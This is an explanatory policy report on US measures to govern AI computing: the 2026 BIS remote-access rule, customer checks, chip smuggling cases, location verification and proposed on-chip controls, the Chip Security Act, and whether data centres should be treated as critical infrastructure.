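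The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to use customer checks in its chip licences in January 2026. It agreed to consider some exports to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200, if the exporter met conditions that included know-your-customer (KYC) checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, guidance from BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, but it did not require legitimate operators of existing data centres to stop using their chips.

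### The BIS rule of November 2026

BIS changed its position on rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. It creates these duties:

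- **Sellers and shippers** need a licence to send advanced AI chips abroad if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies.
- **Data centre operators** need a licence if they start supplying that much after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
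- **Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil** needs a licence, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion especially high there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

BIS will decide case by case on applications from data centres that serve Chinese companies. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used to select what shoppers or social media users see, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

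"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that work as a unit, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings.

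At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to include almost any AI data centre. But a limit on capacity is easier to apply than one on total FLOP, because both sides know how many chips the contract covers before any work begins.

The rule makes KYC checks necessary without setting up the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, and risk penalties if they knowingly supply chips without the required licence. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The licence requirement depends on where the customer has its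 headquarters, regardless of what it is training, so a dangerous project run from a country outside the embargoed group would need no licence on this ground.

The rule also seems to leave out computing inside the United States. It regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes the affected sites as overseas data centres. It would probably not cover a Chinese company that rented from a data centre in Virginia, although the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

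### Reported effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, because Moonshot's providers may still get licences, and those that served it before the rule have until February to apply.

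Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The rule had been in effect for only a week, so it probably explains little of the original delay, but the same source said the rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, better design could make up for some of the lost computing power.

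*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Lenders reacted faster. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese companies, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bloomberg did not report any cancelled deals. So far, the rule has affected plans for data centres more clearly than it has affected any model.

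### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** Developers do not want a provider or a government looking at their data and unreleased models. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only billing records, order details and company information, most of which the company's bank already has. The classifier in the telemetry study also works without access to the customer's data, which strengthens their reply. But the scheme would still collect the home addresses and identity numbers of owners and senior staff. Providers might also need to compare customer lists to detect someone splitting a large project among them. For this, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. Competition law might restrict even that, so they ask the government to publish guidance.

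**Shell companies.** A customer can hide behind a company that exists only on paper, as money launderers do. In reply, Egan and Heim pointed to a US requirement, then about to begin, that companies tell the Treasury who controls them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which weakens this reply. Egan and Heim also argued, more convincingly, that so few customers need enough chips for a frontier model that officials could investigate suspicious ones individually, which would be impossible with millions of bank accounts. The November rule makes that harder, because a limit of about 750 chips brings in many more customers.

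American providers could lose customers who dislike the checks to providers in countries that do not require them. Egan and Heim would limit this by setting a high threshold and persuading allies to adopt the same checks. As a last resort, the United States could refuse to sell chips to countries or companies that did not cooperate. The November rule already relies on control of the chips, so being foreign does not by itself exempt a provider that uses American ones.

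Chinese developers could still turn to providers with Chinese chips. In September, Alibaba announced a new AI chip that its chief executive called the most powerful in China. If Chinese developers move to such chips, American companies will lose the business and the US government will lose a way to see what those developers are doing. The outcome depends mainly on how soon China can make enough good chips. The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably if that takes many years, but if it takes only a few, Egan and Heim's preference for monitoring most Chinese customers rather than cutting them off will look wiser.

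Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also train models on their own chips, and an identity check is pointless when the provider and the customer are the same company. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep the same records for their internal projects as for their customers, but they think this would probably need a new executive order. The government would also be relying on developers' accounts of their own work, a problem that independent providers are supposed to correct. Outside evidence about these companies would have to come from inspections or from the chips.

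## Tracking AI chips and building controls into them

BIS cannot tell from a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia whether they are still there a year later. Matheny's proposal to consider tracking AI hardware covered both where the hardware goes and what its owners use it for. A government can learn where chips go from sales records, a registry, inspections or a signal from the chip. To measure or limit their use without relying on the owner, it would need functions built into the chips, most of which do not exist yet.

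### The scale of smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling after long denials. Huang said the chips are diverted after computer manufacturers have bought them from Nvidia and built them into systems for data centres. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

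Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that journalists and investigators happen to find. But the researcher Haydn Belfield, quoted by Ansari, wrote that most assessments find diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant".

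Even the low estimate is about the size of the cluster Alstott wanted owners to report. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Smuggled chips scattered among many buyers could not do this, so the number any one developer can gather matters as much as the total.

Prosecutions reveal more about how chips are smuggled than about how many. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or perhaps 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Prosecutors said the smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion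 worth of servers. They alleged that the group sent many of the servers on to China and set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find.

### Records, registries and inspections

Sales records are the least burdensome way to track chips because manufacturers already keep them, but the records usually identify only the first buyer. When senators asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about companies that rent out its chips, he replied that the end users are "not my customers".

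A registry would extend the records by giving each advanced chip a unique identity. Its owners would report every transfer from the factory until the chip was destroyed, much as nuclear operators account for uranium. Ansari considers a registry achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant kinds of chip in 2023. Labels are easy to swap, so the identity might come from a physical unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a kind of fingerprint. The security of this technique still needs research.

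Governments can also search existing customs data for suspicious patterns, such as a country suddenly importing far more chips than its data centres could use. This can suggest where to investigate, but it cannot locate a particular chip.

A registry records where each chip should be, but a smuggler has no reason to update it, so an inspector has to compare the entries with the hardware. Checking a random sample of entries can be enough. If 5 per cent of the chips in a large data centre are missing, the chance that a sample of n entries includes none of them is 0.95^n. With 59 entries, that chance falls to just under 5 per cent, so a fairly small sample will probably reveal a large theft. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs to check 299 entries to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

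This calculation assumes the inspector chooses the sample and reads each chip's identity electronically. Counting boxes would not have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. It also assumes the operator cannot borrow chips for the day, which is a reason to give little notice. Ansari rates inspections as ready to use now, but they take a lot of labour and don't show what happens between visits.

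### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification lets a chip supply evidence of its position without a visit. The usual method relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and gives the matching public key to whoever will do the checking.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
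4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most v × t / 2 from the server. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km.

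The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because even a chip in the next room could take 10 ms to reply if its connection were slow. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and the signing itself take time, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. An evader can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot easily make it seem closer. Microwaves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip on a microwave link could be up to 1,500 km away in this example, and a cautious checker would use that figure.

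Even a rough limit can be useful. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 ms is not in China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms to rule China out, allowing for a microwave link. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

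Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries but not neighbouring data centres.

A location check cannot show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company rents it. A chip that fails to respond might be switched off, broken, behind a firewall or in China, so an inspector still has to find out why. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can respond in its place. A location check therefore works best for confirming that declared chips are where they should be.

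Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that the method could run on several dozen servers for less than $1 million over several years. They thought the H100 could already support it, because the chip has a protected area that can hold keys and sign messages.

### What Nvidia offers and opposes

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind called Fleet Intelligence, free software introduced in 2025 that monitors the health of chips and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It uses server readings and communication delays to estimate whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It did not give a start date.

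The software covers more than 100,000 chips, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is fewer than the median estimate of how many chips smugglers took into China in 2024 alone. The chips it covers probably belong to the more honest customers, since a smuggler would avoid installing it. Requiring customers to install it helps, because Nvidia can refuse to supply a company that will not comply.

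A customer's refusal to have its chips checked can be informative. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, NPR reports. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A routine location check might have raised the question of diversion earlier and with less argument about access.

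The requirement covers a neocloud that openly runs Nvidia's chips, but it is still weakest where Huang says the problem lies, because it may not reach a buyer several sales later. Huang told senators that some customers or countries might not accept the software. Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment.

Some of Nvidia's partners worry about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells its systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the November export rule. He said he would still gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. His answer suggests that offering faster licences could win more cooperation than a legal requirement alone.

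Nvidia is much more hostile to controls that could stop a chip. In August 2025 it said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Its support for Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this, since software can report a chip's location without being able to disable it. Nvidia also controls the software and can change it, so a government that used it would depend on Nvidia's account of its own customers.

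### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks for illegal diversion.

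The definition is broad enough to cover hardware, software and physical measures, including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Commerce Department could require every exported chip to respond to location checks, or require only a yearly count, so the effect depends heavily on the rules it writes.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give operators time to move incriminating hardware. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also considers the one-year deadline far too slow. The first point is sound, and the Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise audits. The second is harder to judge, because a year is a long time to turn on existing software but a short time to agree on technical standards and test them on many kinds of server.

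The March text also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so manufacturers would not have to use technology that does not yet exist. As a result, the Act would probably lead to software checks and audits, and would not by itself require better hardware that became available later.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three measures are:

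- **The Chip Security Act**, which would create the tracking duty described above.
- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which would ban sales of chips of the Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The MATCH Act**, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and press allies to do the same.

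The text of the full bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December. The bill would give businesses new duties to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote within days, but that day tracking was still a proposal and Nvidia's requirement was a company policy.

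Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said that any chip leaving the country should carry a tag, "so we can tell what country it goes to". An audit-only rule would not do this, because it would reveal the country only when an inspector found the chip. Nvidia's position has changed. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill, and asked why it now supported a chip bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks mentioned.

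### Functions that record or limit a chip's use

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and sorted them by readiness. Ansari based the ratings on published studies rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where the studies disagreed. Some measures fall into more than one group because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Examples | Main obstacle |
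|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power meters, site inspections, export controls | Coverage and staff |
| Near-term | Chip registry, location checks by signal delay | Engineering and coordination |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches | No working prototype that resists tampering |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, limits on links between chips | No developed design, or doubtful benefit |

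The measures in the first two rows mostly rely on observing chips or on ordinary administration. Those in the third row could check a developer's reported compute or enforce a limit without the owner's cooperation, and an international agreement would need them most.

Compute thresholds rely on developers to report how much compute they use, but chips could measure this by counting operations. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, so adapting them would be the cheapest approach. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and software can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the counts.

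A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor would monitor instructions and data, keep a signed record and erase its secrets if someone broke the seal. One enclosure is easier to protect than a whole chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the design would slow the chip.

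The third approach, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A regulator renews the allowance by sending a signed licence. If the allowance runs out, the block disrupts its part of the circuit and the chip stops working properly. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for good protection against physical attack.

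An off-switch can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. RAND described a scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, the 10,000-chip cluster that needed 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP would need about 79 years. Intel has sold a less drastic version, in which customers pay to unlock features already in the processor.

Another idea is to let each chip communicate quickly only with an approved group of others, so that nobody can combine a large number of chips for training. This looks less promising than it did, because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on several continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the restriction would take years to build and would have to work against the training methods used in the 2030s.

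The slowest part is getting new hardware into use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Software can be deployed faster, as Fleet Intelligence shows, but it is easier for a chip's owner to defeat.

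That owner has physical access to the chip, which makes the problem harder than ordinary computer security. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies trying to avoid a rule, well-funded criminals, and governments. Signed software can stop most attacks by companies. Criminals could measure a chip's power use to extract its key, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. A more serious danger is that a government could insert a hidden flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip.

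Ansari concludes that the controls can be breakable, as long as defeating them costs companies and criminals more than obeying them, and tampering by a government leaves evidence. This is a reasonable standard for finding smuggled chips, because smugglers work in bulk and for profit. It is less reassuring for an off-switch, because one stolen signing key could compromise every chip that accepts it.

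### Objections and replies

Nvidia's warning about security holes applies much more strongly to an off-switch than to a location check. A location check needs only to sign a random number and time the reply. It adds some software that attackers could target, but it gives nobody control over the computation. With an off-switch, an attacker who obtained the signing key could shut down chips used by hospitals and armies as well as those used by smugglers. Petrie's proposal to require several governments' approval would reduce the danger from one leaked key or one reckless government, but it would also make it harder to act against a real smuggler.

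Foreign buyers might distrust American chips that send information to the US government. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that it had any. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical, because a country that depends on imported chips will resist a switch that another country controls, however well it works. Such buyers could turn to Chinese chips, which the US government cannot track. The objection is weaker for location checks, especially if operators can see exactly what the software sends and get their licences faster in return, but a country with an easy alternative may still refuse them.

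Chipmakers cannot add new hardware controls to chips already sold. Software updates might add location checks to the H100 and later chips, but owners have to install the updates, and people who bought smuggled chips will not. The March version of the Chip Security Act would apply to older chips only when someone exported them again or transferred them within a country.

Supporters can reply that old chips matter less as new ones arrive. If total computing capacity doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up a quarter of the total after two years and a sixteenth after four. But 140,000 old chips could still perform 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. Tracking new chips could limit how far a smuggler's customers keep up with the frontier, but it could not stop them from training models of the size that the 2023 proposals were meant to catch.

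The United States can also demand these controls only while buyers need its chips. As of 2023, three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated the manufacture of the most advanced processors. Ansari thinks this advantage could last about as long as the controls take to build. Forecasts of how long China will take to catch up range from several years to decades, and very strict export controls may shorten that time by giving Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips. Another reason location checks are a safer investment than off-switches is that they could be in use while most of the world's AI still runs on American designs.

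## Designating AI computing as critical infrastructure

Knowing where AI chips are does not stop thieves from stealing them, suppliers from tampering with the machines around them, or a drone from disabling the building that houses them. Matheny's proposal to identify AI hardware as critical infrastructure would give the government a larger role in preventing such losses. The size of that role depends on the designation's legal effect, which is more limited than the name suggests.

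### What the label does in US law

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the United States that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition does not list specific industries, so presidents have done so, most recently in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued on 30 April 2024. The memorandum lists 16 sectors, including energy, dams and financial services, and assigns each at least one lead agency.

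In April 2026, Mark Montgomery and Samuel Visner (2026) testified about this system to a House subcommittee. Montgomery is a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and Visner chairs a body that shares threat information among space companies. Montgomery said that the Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten of the sectors and has passed the work for nine of them to CISA. A lead agency identifies risks to its sector, works with the owners and helps them respond to incidents.

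Leading a critical infrastructure sector does not give an agency power to regulate it. Power companies have to meet security standards because Congress passed a separate law on grid reliability in 2005. High-risk chemical plants had to follow federal security rules until July 2023, when Congress let the law authorizing them lapse. The chemical industry stayed on the list of sectors, but CISA could no longer enforce the rules.

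| What comes with being in a listed sector | Does it bind a private owner? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and planning by a lead agency | No | CISA leads for information technology and communications |
| Federal help with security | No, the owner can decline it | Depends on CISA's staff and budget |
| Sharing information about threats | No, but the law protects owners who do | Protections due to expire on 11 December |
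| Reporting cyber incidents to CISA | Not yet | Final rule under White House review |
| Minimum security rules | Only if another law imposes them | No general federal rules for private data centres |

The help includes incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

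DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure had extended the legal protections for sharing threat information to 11 December. GOLD EAGLE also relies on these protections. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups were asking for another ten years.

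Incident reporting is the one part of the system about to become compulsory. A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would give covered companies 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

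The government has not published the final text of the DHS cyber incident reporting rule, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists the range of companies the rule covers among the open questions. But large cloud companies already belong to listed sectors, so they probably don't need a sector of their own to fall under the rule.

### Where data centres stand now

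Published accounts disagree about whether data centres are already designated as critical infrastructure. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that NSM-22 designated them as such. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the national security think tank American Security Project, says the industry has no designation under the memorandum. The second account is closer to the memorandum's text, which lists 16 sectors but none for data centres. However, data centres and cloud services fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, so their operators are still within the system.

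The American Security Project also says that no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack. This seems overstated, since CISA leads both sectors in question. Responsibility is less clear for a data centre that serves mainly one industry, such as banking, where another agency leads.

CISA's planning is the bigger weakness. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, and the last finished national plan from 2013, according to Montgomery. CISA gave congressional auditors a newer communications plan in September 2025 but does not appear to have posted it online, where data centre operators could use it.

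The Trump administration announced a review of critical infrastructure policy that includes NSM-22. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called data centre construction a national security imperative but did not make data centres a sector, and there were still 16 sectors in August 2026. In July 2026, Homeland Security started ANCHOR-CI, a system for meetings between the government and infrastructure companies. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that it lets the director of CISA add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could add a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for a president to change the list of sectors.

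### Theft, tampering and loss of service

According to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), foreign adversaries target American data centres because these facilities concentrate sensitive data, hold export-controlled chips, and depend on control systems that an intruder can manipulate. The resulting dangers differ enough that a single critical infrastructure designation is unlikely to address them all equally well.

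A thief might copy a model's weights over the network or bribe an employee to copy them. Lee also describes side-channel attacks, in which a spy learns what a processor is doing from its fan power, sound or electromagnetic field. Designation could bring a developer better warnings about who is trying to get in, but it would not require anyone to screen staff or install particular defences. Federal rules require physical security for government systems in commercial clouds, but most private operators have no general federal duty to check the backgrounds of people who work near the machines. Stopping a capable foreign intelligence service would take much stronger protections, which are a matter for security standards.

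**Covert tampering.** American companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling equipment from Chinese manufacturers, and a small number of vendors supply the controllers for power, cooling and fire suppression. Someone could tamper with any of these products long before a data centre opens. Designation should help somewhat, because an operator that finds a doctored component can warn other operators. But finding one takes inspections and records of where each part came from, which designation doesn't require. The federal task force on supply chains for these industries expired in January 2026, and by April Homeland Security had not revived it.

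The critical infrastructure label best fits the danger of a loss of service, because the legal definition depends on what happens if a system stops working. Data centres rely on other infrastructure. A medium-sized site uses about 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling, often from a small utility with few IT staff. Data centres can also disrupt the infrastructure they rely on. The American Security Project warns that attackers who controlled a data centre's workload could make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, enough to disturb the local grid. No company can plan for these risks alone, and coordinating between sectors is part of CISA's job.

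The legal definition of critical infrastructure fits poorly with the security problem that started the debate over frontier AI. Copying a model's weights does not disrupt the data centre. If an attack stops a training cluster for a week, the developer loses time and money, but hospitals and banks may be unaffected. The data centres whose loss would be debilitating are mostly those that host services for other organisations, and many of them do little or no frontier training.

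This gap is narrowing as agencies and companies come to rely on AI for daily work. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses in which an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. These figures show how widely agencies use AI, but not how many of these tasks would stop if a model were unavailable for a day, which is the test in the definition.

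### The strikes of March 2026 and the hearing in April

On 1 March 2026, during a US and Israeli bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed damage to the structures and power supply, and that the fire suppression systems caused further water damage. Iranian state media said the sites were attacked because they supported US military and intelligence work. Montgomery testified that one strike did not substantially disrupt services, but another left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services.

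The strikes are good evidence that an enemy will treat commercial data centres as military targets. They are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the public harm Montgomery described came from losing ordinary cloud services.

The United States had already suffered a large outage without an attack. In October 2025, a fault in the system that translates website names into network addresses disrupted one Amazon cloud region for less than a day. It affected airlines, banks, phone companies and payment apps, and Montgomery said it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. He also said Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the data centre market. The products he named are cloud platforms, so the figure probably refers to rented computing rather than buildings.

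Companies usually guard against outages by keeping a duplicate site. If each of two sites is down 1 per cent of the time and the failures are unrelated, both will be down together only 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of three and a half days. Joint outages will be more common if one software error or stolen password can stop both sites, which is more likely when the same company runs them. Designation would not reduce the market's concentration, but it would be fairly easy to organise, since officials could reach most of the market by talking to three companies.

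The House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection met on 29 April. It wanted to know whether Homeland Security had the powers, resources and sector structure to defend these systems, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026). Several proposals came out of the hearing and the months around it:

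- **A data centre sector.** Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group, saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council for data centres. The American Security Project wants a full 17th sector under CISA, with federal security baselines and more money.
- **A joint sector for data centres and cloud companies.** Montgomery suggested this because the same firms own much of both, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. His written testimony asked for less: it wanted Congress to make CISA explain how data centres and cloud services fit into the existing sectors.
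- **An AI sector.** In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed covering models, weights, chips and data centres together, with CISA in charge of cyber threats.
- **A list of important sites.** The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* would have the government name "National Compute Nodes", clusters of data centres that matter to both the economy and the armed forces. They would get physical defences like those of strategic ports, and priority for electricity and scarce equipment.

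The four witnesses may not have been unanimous. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that they all agreed when a congressman asked whether the United States should follow Britain in having separate sectors for data centres, space and telecommunications. CyberScoop reported that one of them, Scott Algeier, took no position on a separate sector. Algeier runs the IT industry's centre for sharing threat information, which has a group for data centre providers, and he said these providers were already part of the discussions.

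A joint sector looks better than one for data centres alone, because separating a cloud company's buildings from the software that runs in them would recreate the present confusion. The AI sector would at least include model weights, which other proposals mostly treat as ordinary data stored in a building. But it would also include chip factories and the companies that deploy models, whose security problems have little in common. A list of sites would concentrate protection where it matters most, but publishing the list would also help attackers choose targets.

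### Britain's designation and the duties that came later

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to its list in nearly a decade. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats, gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and promised to coordinate the emergency services in a crisis. As in the United States, the designation itself imposed no security rules on private owners.

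The government proposed legal duties for data centres separately, in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced to Parliament in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would require data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load to manage their security risks. The minimum would be 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company runs only for its own use. Operators would have to notify regulators of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches, regulators could fine a company up to £17 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

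A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt powers roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips. This is close to the 750 or so chips that BIS treats as significant in its remote access rule, and far below the size of a frontier training cluster. The British threshold makes sense for keeping services running, since people depend on many small sites, but it would not help officials identify the few sites where model theft would be most dangerous.

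Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure through an announcement, but the duties needed legislation, which ministers introduced 14 months later. That order is useful evidence for the American debate, though Congress could also write duties for data centres without anyone creating a new sector first.

### A label without staff, money or duties

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". Several of the people the site quoted sell security services, so they have an interest in a more substantial programme, but CISA's recent history supports Krell's complaint.

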